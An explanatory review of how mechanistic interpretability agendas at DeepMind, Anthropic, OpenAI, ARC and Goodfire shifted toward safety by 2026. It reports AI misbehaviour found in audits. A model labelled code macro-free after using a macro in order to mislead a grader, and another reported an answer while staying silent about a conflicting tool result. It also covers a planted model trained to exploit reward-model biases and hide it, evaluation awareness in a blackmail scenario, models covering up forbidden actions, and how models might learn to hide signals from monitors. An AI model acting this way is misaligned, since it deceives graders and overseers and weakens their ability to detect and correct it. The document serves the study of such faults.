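Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer. The companion post describes research on them as badly neglected and proposes studying which steps in the chain led to the answer. Circuit methods normally explain only one token, and a model with 50 layers can do about 100 computations in sequence to produce it. Over a chain of 1,000 tokens, it can do about 100,000. The model may also have copied its final answer from much earlier in the chain, so explaining only the last token could miss all the important computation.

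One technique is to measure how much a sentence in the chain matters. Researchers restart the model 100 times from just before the sentence and 100 times from just after it, and compare how often it gets the right answer:

importance = P(correct | chain including the sentence) − P(correct | chain up to the sentence)

If the model is right in 40 of 100 runs without the sentence and 85 of 100 with it, the sentence raises the chance of a right answer by about 45 percentage points. With so few runs, a difference of 10 points could easily be luck. Researchers can then use other tools to study the sentences that matter most. The work would succeed if it explained how the whole chain, not just its last step, led the model to a particular decision, such as adding the security flaw.

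The team also expects future models to reason in vectors instead of words, which would prevent people from reading their reasoning. It wants a way to translate these vectors into language, but isn't sure which of today's experimental models are good stand-ins for later ones. In 2026, Nanda helped introduce WorkspaceBench, a set of 3,356 questions that test how well tools can turn a model's intermediate results into text.

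Model diffing asks what changed between two models. Constantin Venhoff and Iván Arcuschin, whom the DeepMind team supervised, compared a reasoning model with the base model it came from. For each token in the reasoning model's chains of thought, they measured how far apart the two models' predictions were:

D = Σ p(t) log [p(t)/q(t)]

The sum covers every possible next token t, and p(t) and q(t) are the probabilities that the two models give it. D is zero when the models agree completely. It was small for most tokens and large at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model rechecks its work. The base model could also recheck its work fairly well if someone supplied the "Wait".

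To test this explanation, they had the base model write the reasoning and used the reasoning model only to decide when to backtrack. The combination recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance, which is good evidence that training had largely taught the model when to use skills it already had. For safety, success would mean being able to tell developers what a new safety technique had changed in their model.

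Model diffing may not require access to a model's internals either. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) compared an SAE-based method for describing differences between models' responses with one that simply uses a language model. The two did about equally well overall, with different strengths. Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* describes very simple AI agents that write their own prompts to look for differences, which may help them find rare differences that a fixed set of prompts would miss.

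### Monitoring and training

Probes are attractive as monitors because they reuse numbers the model has already computed, so they need very little extra compute. It is still unclear whether they can reliably detect things like deception or sabotage while a model is in use. The harmful-intent probe is encouraging, but deception is harder to define and real examples of it are harder to find. A successful probe would check everything using little compute and pass suspicious cases to slower, more compute-intensive monitors.

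The last of these targets is to influence what a model learns in training. Training data sometimes contains a misleading pattern that nobody can realistically remove, such as hints that the model is in training, so the aim is to stop the model from learning the pattern without changing the data. Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang, also supervised by the team, tried this on data in which every example contained the misleading pattern. After several ideas failed, they found that they could identify the directions in the activations that represented the unwanted concept and remove them during fine-tuning.

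Their method can reduce emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of harmful examples makes it behave badly in general. It succeeds if the model learns the intended lesson without the unwanted one. The team warns that enough training can defeat any such method, and that developers would have to alter their training systems to use it. Better data is often a simpler solution. In 2026, Engels and colleagues on the DeepMind team traced many of Gemini's safety-related properties to supervised fine-tuning, the stage at which a model learns from example answers. This suggests one place to look for data to remove.

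### What the agenda plays down

- **Full reverse engineering.** The team considers it one bet among several and no longer thinks that safety depends on it. Some researchers disagree.
- **Better SAE reconstruction scores.** The team wants researchers to judge SAEs, like every other method, by what they make possible.
- **Toy models, GPT-2 Small and models deliberately trained to have a flaw**, at least as places to explore. The team worries that findings from them won't carry over to the most capable models, so it expects a project that uses them to have an especially convincing theory of change and proxy task.
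- **Basic science with no test of progress.** Members of the team disagree about how much of it the field needs, but they agree that some researchers should do it.
- **The idea that looking inside a model is more rigorous than studying its behaviour.** The team used to believe this, but now thinks that either approach can mislead.

The advice on toy models and GPT-2 Small departs most sharply from Nanda's 2022 list. But the team has not abandoned the tools it plays down. On 19 December 2025, less than three weeks after the two posts, Google DeepMind (2025) announced Gemma Scope 2, a collection of SAEs and transcoders for its Gemma models. It hoped the collection would help others study jailbreaks and cases where a model's stated reasoning does not match its internal computation.

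## What does Anthropic now say interpretability should study?

In April 2025, eight months before Google DeepMind explained its change of course, Amodei announced that Anthropic aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He compared the tool he wanted to an MRI scanner. Developers would scan a new model for tendencies to lie or seek power, for weaknesses that jailbreaks could exploit, and for strengths and gaps in its abilities. They would then retrain the model and scan it again to check whether the retraining had worked.

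Amodei argued that testing a model's behaviour can't replace looking inside it. He compared questioning a model to find out whether it is deceptive to asking someone whether they are a terrorist. The answer may tell you something, but nobody should rely on it. Developers can discover each jailbreak only by trying it, but if they could look inside the model, they might be able to block all jailbreaks systematically.

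Amodei had some early evidence that this was feasible. In one exercise, a team planted a fault in a model and several other teams looked for it. More than one found it, and some of those used interpretability tools effectively. But he expected a model to contain millions of circuits, and researchers had traced only a small number, by hand. Anthropic was therefore working on ways to automate the tracing.

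In the essay, Amodei was willing to bet strongly on reliable scans within five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035, but Anthropic's goal was 2027. He also thought that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027. He seems to have based the goal on when developers would need the tools rather than when he expected them to be ready.

Amodei urged other AI companies to put more resources into interpretability. He also encouraged academics to join because much of the work needs little compute, and neuroscientists because they would find it far easier to collect data from artificial networks than from brains. He opposed making scans a legal requirement because nobody yet knew what such a law should specify. He preferred requiring companies to disclose how they use interpretability when testing models.

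### From complete explanations to present-day safety

On 3 December 2026, Lindsey said that Anthropic's interpretability team had changed its priorities over the previous year. The team had mainly been trying to fully understand neural networks by splitting them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. It had since moved, as DeepMind's team had earlier, towards work likely to help with safety. Lindsey expects some of this work to help immediately and some within 6 to 18 months.

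One reason is that people may soon learn less from reading what models write. Developers now monitor models largely through their outputs and written reasoning. This fails if a model does the important part of the work without writing it down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Both companies found the same trend, though neither result shows that a model is hiding anything.

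The team therefore wants to build, test and deploy monitors that read activations directly. It wants to find out whether a model represents something worrying that it doesn't put into words, and whether a monitor can catch it during training or use.

Lindsey's next reason is that models have already misbehaved outside tests. Claude and other AI systems have directed cyber exploits at real people and systems, and have tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Anthropic's interpretability team has put a lot of work into investigating what the model was "thinking" in such incidents and what in the context led to its decision. DeepMind's team has much the same question when it tries to tell scheming from confusion. Lindsey adds that the public needs explanations it can follow, which is hard for a field that usually presents its results as diagrams of features.

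The team also wants to predict how training will affect a model's alignment. Developers train a model on a limited set of examples but need to know how it will behave in other situations. In emergent misalignment, for example, training on a narrow task can make a model misaligned on unrelated ones. Researchers working on this problem ask what a model has learned from its training and which of its other behaviours will change as a result.

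Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, studied a question of this kind in the Anthropic Fellows Program. They compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron before fine-tuning. Their models included some with backdoors, some that showed emergent misalignment, and some that had gone through subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's apparently unrelated output. They concluded that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in earlier training. If that holds widely, researchers might be able to predict some effects of fine-tuning from what is already in the model.

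They also examined models that developers had trained to forget dangerous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. A test of the model's answers could miss the hidden knowledge, so this is a good example of a safety question that requires examining the model's internals.

The team also continues to do basic research on what Lindsey calls model cognition, at several levels of abstraction. For example, the Jacobian lens reads out the concepts that a model represents in its middle layers. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly. The original lens averaged these tables over many positions in text, including some that added a lot of noise. In October 2026, Anthropic described an improved version that sorts the activations into clusters, calculates a table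 for each cluster and largely discards the clusters that give poor results. It more reliably revealed the intermediate results that a model uses in its reasoning.

### Turning activations into text and back

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) give a more detailed view of the same middle layers and are a good example of the new direction. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains that researchers have learned a lot from SAEs and similar tools but still have to interpret their outputs. An NLA instead produces ordinary sentences.

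An NLA consists of two language models. The first, the verbalizer, receives a single activation and writes a description of it. The second, the reconstructor, predicts the activation from the description alone. If the description omits something important, the reconstruction will be poor. An SAE works on the same principle but passes on a list of feature strengths instead of text.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained the pair to minimise the average value of

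‖h − R(z)‖²,

where h is the activation, z is the description and R(z) is the reconstruction. They reported the result as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − R(z)‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing the average would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1.

Both models start as copies of the model under study, though the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one where the activation came from. At first the verbalizer writes nonsense, because it has never received a middle-layer activation in place of a word. So the researchers started by training both models on descriptions by Claude Opus 4.5, which read snippets of text and described what a language model would probably use to predict the next word. The verbalizer learned to write these descriptions from the activation at the end of each snippet, and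 the reconstructor learned to produce the activation from the description. This usually brought the score to between 0.3 and 0.4.

The main training then used reinforcement learning, which rewarded the verbalizer more the closer the reconstruction came to the original, while the reconstructor was trained on the same descriptions. The finished NLAs scored between 0.6 and 0.8. A score of 0.7 means the remaining squared error is 30% of the squared error from always guessing the average.

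The formula doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable, so the two models could in principle develop a private code. The practice stage and a penalty in the main training for drifting too far seem to have prevented this. When the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points or translated them into French, the score fell only slightly. It would have fallen much further if the models had been using a code that depended on exact wording. However, the quality of the writing declined steadily during training.

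### Auditing Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used NLAs to investigate several oddities in Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it. Early versions sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case the model answered in Russian, and the NLA descriptions referred to Russian well before the reply began. The prompt mentioned vodka, but the references to Russian came before that word, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed it to "champagne". The model seemed to persistently treat the user as a native Russian speaker, despite the English prompt.

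This suggested that someone might have translated the prompts in some training examples into English but left the answers in the original language. The researchers looked for such examples and found them. This strongly supports the explanation, because the training data is evidence that doesn't depend on the NLA.

In another case, the researchers gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and rigged its calculator to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. According to the descriptions, it had worked out 491 before using the tool and then relied on that earlier answer. The descriptions referred to deception only at the point where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive anyone. An attribution graph, which estimates how much individual features contributed to an output,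 also showed that the early calculation contributed more to the answer than the tool's result did.

NLAs also gave evidence of evaluation awareness that the model did not express. In one test, Opus 4.6 learned that an engineer was about to replace it and that he was having an affair. In the published example, the model did not blackmail him, and its reasoning never mentioned a test. But an NLA description of its activations included the phrase "constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

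To measure this more widely, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 random positions from each of the model's responses. They counted a response as aware if at least one of the 50 descriptions referred to a test. More than 5% of responses counted as aware on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never wrote that it was being tested. Two of 50 ordinary coding sessions also counted as aware, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

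The comparison with ordinary use is fairly imprecise, because two cases in 50 are consistent with a true rate from about 0.5% to 14%. An evaluation just above 5% may therefore be no different from ordinary use. The rates also depend heavily on the counting rule. If one description in 100 mentioned a test by mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the rule would flag about 40% of responses. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that the rule is arbitrary and use the rates only to compare conditions.

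Their other checks are more convincing. Steering the model towards evaluation awareness increased the measured rate on all six evaluations they tried, and steering away from it reduced the rate. Rewriting prompts to be more realistic did not increase the rate on any of the 11 evaluations, although several of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

The method did worst on the blackmail test, where the model wrote about being tested more often than the NLA detected it. This is partly because fifty positions are a small sample of a response thousands of tokens long. But even the descriptions taken right beside the model's written remarks about being tested did not mention testing. Anthropic still plans to include NLA checks for evaluation awareness in future pre-release audits.

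### Finding a planted motive

The researchers also tested NLAs on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a known fault. Other Anthropic researchers had trained it on documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate. Further training taught Haiku to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

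The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. To succeed, it had to discover that Haiku knew of these biases and was exploiting them, not just notice the chocolate. The researchers varied the auditor's tools and how much of Haiku's training data it could search.

| Training data the auditor could search | Did an NLA help? | Did an SAE help? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | No |
| Only the early data, including the fake documents | No, because text search already worked well | No |
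| All of it | Yes | No |

The first row matters most because an auditor with an NLA could identify the motive without any documents to search. In an earlier exercise of this kind, searchers could succeed by finding suspicious documents, as DeepMind's team had complained. A typical successful auditor got Haiku to add chocolate to a recipe, then found a description of this as a known reward-model bias. The SAE had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea that connected the biases.

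The last row is less impressive than it looks, because the NLA was partly making up for a poor search. When the auditor had all the data, it tended to assume the fault came from the later stages of training and mostly searched there. An auditor with only the early data found the fake documents almost at once.

The researchers also had an advantage in choosing which layer to study. They trained the NLA on a layer just before the middle of Haiku, where earlier research had located a feature for reward-model bias. Explanations from NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned individual biases but not the idea behind them. Auditors of a real model, who wouldn't already know what was wrong with it, could easily choose the wrong layer.

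### What NLAs can't do

NLA descriptions often include fabricated details. One description of a model writing a poem quoted an earlier line that did not exist. Claims about the general theme of a text are more often right than claims about names or quotations, and a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs at several positions. Researchers most want to know what the model believes, but they can only check claims about the text it has read.

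Nobody can tell which part of an activation led the verbalizer to write a particular sentence. Because the verbalizer is a large language model, it might infer something that the activation doesn't contain. A probe is much less able to do this because it only performs a simple calculation on the activation. NLAs also don't show how the model computed anything, and a model may contain information that it can't put into words. For example, a model with a backdoor may be unable to describe the trigger, even when other methods can find it.

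The compute that NLAs require is another obstacle. For Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, the main training took a day and a half on 16 high-end graphics processors. Once trained, an NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every position in a 10,000-token conversation would take about five million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider much longer conversations impractical, although audits of models in use often involve longer ones. They also rule out running NLAs on every token during a model's training. Of the jobs Lindsey describes, NLAs therefore suit investigations much better than constant monitoring, for which probes remain more practical.

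### What remains of the older programme

Anthropic still studies features and neurons. In May 2026, it reported that a feature's connections to later parts of the network help predict whether the feature will steer the model's behaviour. The next month, it published an update on SAEs that average over a whole turn of a conversation. The older tools also support the newer ones, since the attribution graph that confirmed the calculator finding used SAE features.

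Some researchers at Anthropic have returned to studying single neurons, which the company's earlier work on superposition had treated as a poor unit of analysis. Shone and Dunlap found that individual neurons detected harmful text better than keyword searches did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with individual neurons worked about as well as steering them with trained methods, and required no additional training.

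Completely explaining a network is no longer the team's main aim. Researchers now have less reason to catalogue features and more reason to study those that might expose a fault. Several of the projects on components, including those on neurons and turn-averaged SAEs, came from the fellowship programme. This is only weak evidence that permanent staff are busy with other things, because a fellow also invented the original version of NLAs.

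### Has Anthropic met its goal for 2027?

The published evidence doesn't show that interpretability can reliably detect most problems in a model. The deadline may not have passed, since "by 2027" could mean by the beginning or by the end of that year. But some of the work that Lindsey expects to produce results within 6 to 18 months would not do so until 2028.

Much of the success so far has been in explaining problems, not detecting them. Opus 4.6's answers in Russian were plain to see, and automated tests of its behaviour had already shown that it ignored tool results. NLAs then helped to find out why. Unspoken evaluation awareness is a better example of detection, as is a case from the audit of Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had told the model to complete a task without using macros (short commands that stand for longer ones). It used one anyway and labelled its code as macro-free. The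 NLA described this as a trick to mislead whoever was grading the task, though the model's written output never mentioned a grader.

Nobody knows how many problems a real model has, so it is hard to establish whether a tool finds "most" of them. Researchers do know the total when they have planted the faults themselves. Haiku had 47 biases to find, and NLAs did not significantly increase the number the auditor found. They mainly helped the auditor see what the biases had in common.

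Anthropic has changed how it pursues its goal more than the goal itself. Amodei thought each advance would make it somewhat easier to diagnose problems, and he never said a useful scan required a complete account of a model. Lindsey still wants to catch misbehaviour as it happens. But in 2025 Amodei imagined a general scan that would find faults nobody suspected. Investigating an incident is easier, because the investigators already know that something went wrong and roughly where to look. A team could become very good at such investigations and still be far from building the scan he described.

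## Who still recommends full reverse engineering, and what would they study?

Leo Gao of OpenAI argues that researchers should still try to understand neural networks completely, although he accepts that this may be impossible. He published *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025) on 5 December 2025, four days after Google DeepMind's team announced that it had given up this goal. The piece gives his personal opinion, not his team's plan.

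Others with ambitious aims favor different methods. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to calculate how often a model would fail. Nick Cammarata, now at the AI start-up Goodfire, thinks researchers can read most neurons directly.

### Simple circuits first

Gao's first reason for wanting complete understanding is that researchers often can't tell from a model's behaviour what it is doing, such as whether it is scheming. He compares studying behaviour to fixing a program by making it print messages as it runs. Each message reveals little, and a handful can mislead. A debugger, which shows the program's internal state, often reveals at once that several of the programmer's assumptions were wrong.

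He also expects future AI to differ greatly from today's models. Developers who know why a safety method works can judge which changes would break it. If they know only that it works, they may get no warning before it fails.

Gao most wants to extend his team's work on circuit sparsity. The team trains new language models with few connections between components, so that their circuits are small. The Mary-and-John circuit has 26 attention heads with 64 channels each, or 1,664 channels in all. Gao reports that his team can explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about six channels and neurons, and that a person can often fully understand one of these small circuits in a day.

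The new circuits also passed a slightly harder test. Wang and colleagues replaced everything outside their circuit with averages from similar sentences, which preserved whatever those sentences had in common. Gao's team used averages from the whole range of training text, which removes that shared information.

Gao acknowledges that the comparison isn't entirely fair, because his team built its models to be readable, while Wang and colleagues studied an existing one. He guesses that the method will extend to existing models. He also reports that randomly chosen neurons in his team's models are much harder to interpret than those in the circuits the team picked out, so the team is still far from understanding a whole model.

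Gao's next milestone is an interpretable equivalent of GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model. He expects researchers to learn from it how to build an interpretable GPT-2, perhaps because the same patterns recur in larger models. A method that needs too much compute for the largest models could therefore be useful. He is also interested in Anthropic's circuit tracing, which is less rigorous but works on larger models, and in methods that split a network's weights instead of its activations.

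Gao thinks full reverse engineering has the good tests of progress that DeepMind's team said work on SAEs lacked. To test an explanation of a feature, researchers can use it to predict the feature's activations, then replace the real values in the model with the predictions. If the explanation is right, the model should perform as well as before. To test a circuit, they can replace activations with others that the explanation treats as interchangeable, a method called causal scrubbing.

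Every existing technique scores zero on the strictest tests that Gao's colleagues can devise, so researchers use weaker tests and try to work up to stricter ones. Gao admits this creates a bad incentive, since a circuit that passes a stricter test may look no more impressive than older results. He wants the field to give more credit for rigour.

These tests are better than an SAE's reconstruction score because they check the explanation itself, but they leave open DeepMind's question about usefulness. A perfect score on a GPT-1-sized model would show that someone understood that model, but the value of that understanding for safety would depend on how much of it carried over to current models.

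### Can anyone understand a whole model?

One reader replied to Gao that the goal is unattainable because a large model contains more detail about the world than any person can hold in mind. Having plenty of time for each question doesn't solve the problem, because a fully reliable answer requires ruling out hidden structure anywhere in the model that would change the answer.

The same reader considered a weaker goal of giving answers that are well supported but not certain. Even this is difficult, because some model components compensate when researchers switch others off. The reader also asked why work that no longer aims for certainty should be called ambitious instead of pragmatic. The reader still liked most of the projects Gao described and wanted the field to continue them, partly because they may still apply to very different AI systems.

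A mathematician raised another possibility in the comments, that researchers might explain a model's behaviour on many small sets of inputs without finding one explanation that covers them all. These partial explanations could help researchers investigate incidents, but would give little assurance about inputs outside those sets.

Gao's case doesn't depend on reaching the final goal, since simpler circuits and stricter tests would be useful along the way. The objection is stronger against any promise that full understanding will one day prove a model safe.

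### Estimating failures that nobody has seen

ARC's plan avoids part of this problem because no person has to hold the explanation in mind. An algorithm would use facts about a network's structure to estimate how often the network would do something catastrophic. Sampling a model's behaviour reveals little about failures too rare to appear in the sample, and Winer hopes to estimate their rate without observing any.

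A very small network shows the idea. Suppose it has one neuron, which computes 3x₁ + 4x₂, and the network fails if the result exceeds 25. The inputs x₁ and x₂ are independent random numbers from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The result then also follows a bell curve, with mean 0 and standard deviation √(3² + 4²) = 5. Failure therefore requires a result five standard deviations above the mean:

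P(3x₁ + 4x₂ > 25) = P(Z > 5) ≈ 0.00000029

Here Z is a random number from the original bell curve. The network fails about once in 3.5 million inputs, and the calculation used only its weights and a description of its inputs. Someone who tried 100,000 random inputs would have a 97% chance of seeing no failures. If they saw none, they could say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate was below about 1 in 33,000, roughly 100 times the true rate.

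Larger networks are much harder because the neurons in later layers depend on one another and their results no longer follow a simple curve. ARC's working conjecture is that, for every type of network, some method of estimating such quantities from the weights does at least as well as sampling, on average over networks with random weights. ARC calls this the Matching Sampling Principle. One of ARC's main results is an algorithm that does better than sampling at estimating the average output of multilayer perceptrons, which are simple networks of stacked layers of neurons.

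Training makes a model's weights far from random, which can make an estimate badly wrong. Suppose a catastrophe happens only if two internal safeguards fail on the same input, and each fails on 1 input in 1,000. An estimate that treats the failures as independent would put the rate of catastrophe at 1 input in a million, but if training has made both safeguards rely on the same feature, they may always fail together, on 1 input in 1,000. ARC therefore wants to watch a model during training, detect structure like this as it forms, and pass it to the estimator as "advice". Developers would then train the model to lower the estimated rate of catastrophe.

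Winer calls an estimator "mechanistic" if it never assumes that unseen behaviour resembles behaviour already seen. This rule applies to a model's parts as well as to the whole, so if two neurons rise and fall together on 100 inputs, the estimator may not assume that they always do. Winer admits that ARC has no precise definition of "mechanistic". Still, the rule explains why the approach might work against deception, because the estimator would not treat a deceptive model's good behaviour in tests as evidence that it behaves well elsewhere.

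The agenda gives researchers several things to study:

- **Estimators for more kinds of computation.** Winer suggests dividing this work among academics, with one extending ARC's results to transformers and another studying abstract computers called Turing machines.
- **Ways to detect structure during training** and turn it into advice.
- **Realistic inputs.** Anyone can describe a bell curve exactly, but developers know the messages that people send to a chatbot only through examples.
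- **A mathematical definition of good behaviour**, even one that would take too long to compute in practice.
- **Mechanistic anomaly detection**, which means checking whether an output looks good for the right reasons. Winer considers this optional.

David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, wrote three posts in 2025 about obstacles to ARC's agenda, covering finding explanations, detecting anomalies and estimating low probabilities. Hilton (2025), in *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda*, recommended the posts to readers who wanted to understand the objections. Winer notes that much of what ARC now considers central, including its work on the Matching Sampling Principle, came after the posts.

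The one-neuron network shows why low probabilities remain difficult to estimate. Suppose the real inputs have a standard deviation of 1.25 instead of 1. A result of 25 is then only four standard deviations above the mean, and the network fails about once in 32,000 inputs, or 110 times as often as estimated. A small error in describing the inputs, which would hardly affect an estimate of average behaviour, can make an estimate of rare failures useless. ARC's plan also needs an estimator that stays accurate when developers train a model against it. Otherwise, because of the estimator's mistakes, training could lower the estimated failure rate while leaving the model just as dangerous.

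### Are neurons readable after all?

Cammarata argued in an October 2026 essay that researchers mostly don't need to undo superposition before fully reverse engineering a network, though most plans for doing so have assumed they must. He wants researchers to study neurons and the circuits between them directly, watch them change during training, and use AI agents to run many experiments.

Cammarata's most detailed evidence comes from InceptionV1, the image model at the centre of *Zoom In*. Researchers had been able to make sense of almost none of the neurons in its last layer. He retrained the model with later improvements in network design, keeping the size and training data the same, and found 99–100% of that layer's neurons easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller networks covered broader categories, such as cars in general, while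 neurons in the larger ones covered particular kinds of car. If superposition were the explanation, the smaller networks should have packed more unrelated things into each neuron.

He also reinterprets the example in which a car feature seemed to spread over neurons for dogs. He argues that this would be superposition only if later neurons recovered the car feature from the combination, and that none do.

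The evidence on language models is more preliminary. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". In Qwen3-32B, an open model, he estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job and 7% have two related jobs. He doesn't yet understand 2–4% of them. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, but it used an older model, different tools and a different measure. He warns that the new percentages depend on where he draws the line between one job and two, and he calls the essay a working hypothesis.

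Reactions to the essay varied widely, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review. One researcher called the essay a major moment in scientific history. Chris Potts of Stanford considered it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of ARC wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Nanda found the work interesting but didn't think it changed the field's overall prospects much. He also thought Cammarata had stretched the word "readable" too far, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026). Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken his claims too far.

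Goodfire also has a commercial interest in the result. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI had discussed buying Goodfire or forming a partnership with it, and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

Research outside Goodfire supports part of the claim. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at both what activates each neuron and what it adds to a model's output. One neuron, for example, activates for two seemingly unrelated inputs, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but adds "John" in both cases. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

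A network can be hard to understand even if its neurons are readable. A November 2026 technical paper from Goodfire kept only the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in a model's selected experts, about 8%, and the model's prediction error rose by just 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same error limit to 23 open models. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold because the largest model has many more neurons.

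A researcher would still have to work out how all these neurons combine. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of the neurons involved represent something related to the fact. The combinations may be what matters for safety because, as Winer points out, no single neuron can be deceptive. A researcher who checked neurons one at a time could miss deception that arises from how they interact.

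Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, agrees with Cammarata about neurons. But she expects something like superposition in the running total that passes information between layers, where the need for compression is greater. If she is right, researchers could describe neurons without SAEs but might still need other tools to follow information between layers.

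### Discoveries without a theory of change

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who formerly worked at OpenAI, criticised DeepMind's way of choosing problems in a comment under its post. He argued that important discoveries often come from curiosity, and that hardly anyone could have given a theory of change for the biggest ones beforehand. He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how their theories would change the world before inventing them, and considering only plans that would bring benefits within ten years. Ngo still considered pragmatic interpretability more principled than much other safety research.

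Other readers replied that small, practical steps produce most of the world's progress and could greatly reduce the risks from AI. One pointed out that curiosity had helped create those risks by driving AI research. Ngo answered that early AI researchers had tried to understand intelligence, and that the field stopped trying when it began to pursue measurable performance. He conceded that such explanations are easy to construct in hindsight.

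DeepMind's post had anticipated much of this objection and accepted that it might be right. The team still wants more researchers to move towards practical problems, because it expects curiosity-driven work, which many researchers enjoy most, to attract more people than its value justifies. It also says that persevering with a great idea is easier than knowing which ideas are great. Its time limits are meant to make people decide consciously whether to continue, and it allows longer ones for work such as designing new kinds of network.

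Ngo's examples are most convincing as an argument against requiring researchers to know in advance how a discovery will be used. They don't show that researchers can do without tests, since Newton could check his theory against the known orbits of the planets without knowing what anyone would use it for. DeepMind's exploratory projects similarly let researchers test ideas before they know the use, so the remaining disagreement is largely about how long a researcher should continue without a result. On that question, DeepMind's position is more convincing for a beginner with several plausible ideas and little evidence for any of them, while Ngo's is more convincing for an experienced researcher with a question too large to test in a few weeks.

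### Does comparison with simple methods crowd out understanding?

The blog post *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* makes a different objection, to DeepMind's call for researchers to compare interpretability results with those of simpler methods that avoid the extra work of looking inside a model. Interpretability can teach people something about a model, or it can improve a practical result such as the accuracy of a monitor. The post predicts that research will survive only if it outperforms the simpler methods, whether or not it explains anything.

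DeepMind's comparison of probes and SAEs on harmful prompts gives this worry some support. It left open whether the model had a simple concept of harmful intent. A team that only needs a good detector has little reason to answer that question about how the model works.

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* is less convincing when it argues that natural language autoencoders (NLAs) may fail on both counts. NLAs have the weaknesses it describes, but they also helped Anthropic explain why Claude answered in Russian, and the training data confirmed the explanation.

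The DeepMind team replies that a proxy task can test understanding. Researchers might look for a goal hidden in a model, or use their explanation to make a prediction that could turn out to be wrong. The team considers comparison with simple methods crucial for anyone proposing a new method. It asks people explaining a model mainly for successful predictions, provided that the explanation matters for safety. This largely answers the objection in principle. But the team expects most useful contributions to be methods, because today's models differ so much from the future ones it worries about, so most projects would still have to be compared with simple methods.

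A reader of Gao's post gave another reason to look beyond present results. Developers who use a signal inside a model to decide how to train it may teach the model to hide that signal. A simple probe could therefore outperform other methods in every comparison today and fail on a later model. Someone who understood the cause of the bad behaviour might be able to correct it directly, which might be harder for the model to evade.

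The same reader thought a research programme could be promising if it might succeed after ten years of work, perhaps with a lot of help from AI. If AGI arrives as soon as DeepMind's team thinks it might, developers will need whatever monitors they can build from existing methods, and a complete account of GPT-1 may come too late. Gao's approach is much more promising if there is more time, or if AI systems do much of the work.

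## Did the recommendations move toward safety applications?

The recommendations named many more dangerous behaviours by 2026 than they had in 2022, and Google DeepMind's team had begun to judge its research by results on measurable tasks. Nanda and Anthropic's researchers were already worried about deception in 2022, so the main reason for doing interpretability changed much less.

### Four documents side by side

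The table below compares 11 targets across the 2022 list, the 2025 review, Google DeepMind's two posts of December 2025 and Anthropic's update of December 2026.

A target is central if the paper gives it its own heading or names it as a main research direction. It is mentioned if the paper only briefly proposes work on it, or proposes work on only part of it. It is absent if the paper proposes no work on it, even if the paper describes it as an obstacle or as a reason for studying something else.

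For the 2022 list, the categories and subcategories in the 339-entry spreadsheet count as headings. The Anthropic column is based on Lindsey's four directions: monitoring for misalignment that a model doesn't put into words, finding the causes of unwanted behaviour, the basic science of model cognition, and generalisation (how training affects a model's behaviour in other situations). An asterisk marks a cell where a broader direction was read as including the target, so another reader might code it differently.

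| Target | 2022 list | 2025 review | Google DeepMind 2025 | Anthropic 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks | Central | Mentioned | Absent | Absent |
| Factual recall | Mentioned | Mentioned | Absent | Absent |
| Superposition | Central | Central | Absent | Absent |
| Training dynamics | Central | Mentioned | Mentioned* | Mentioned* |
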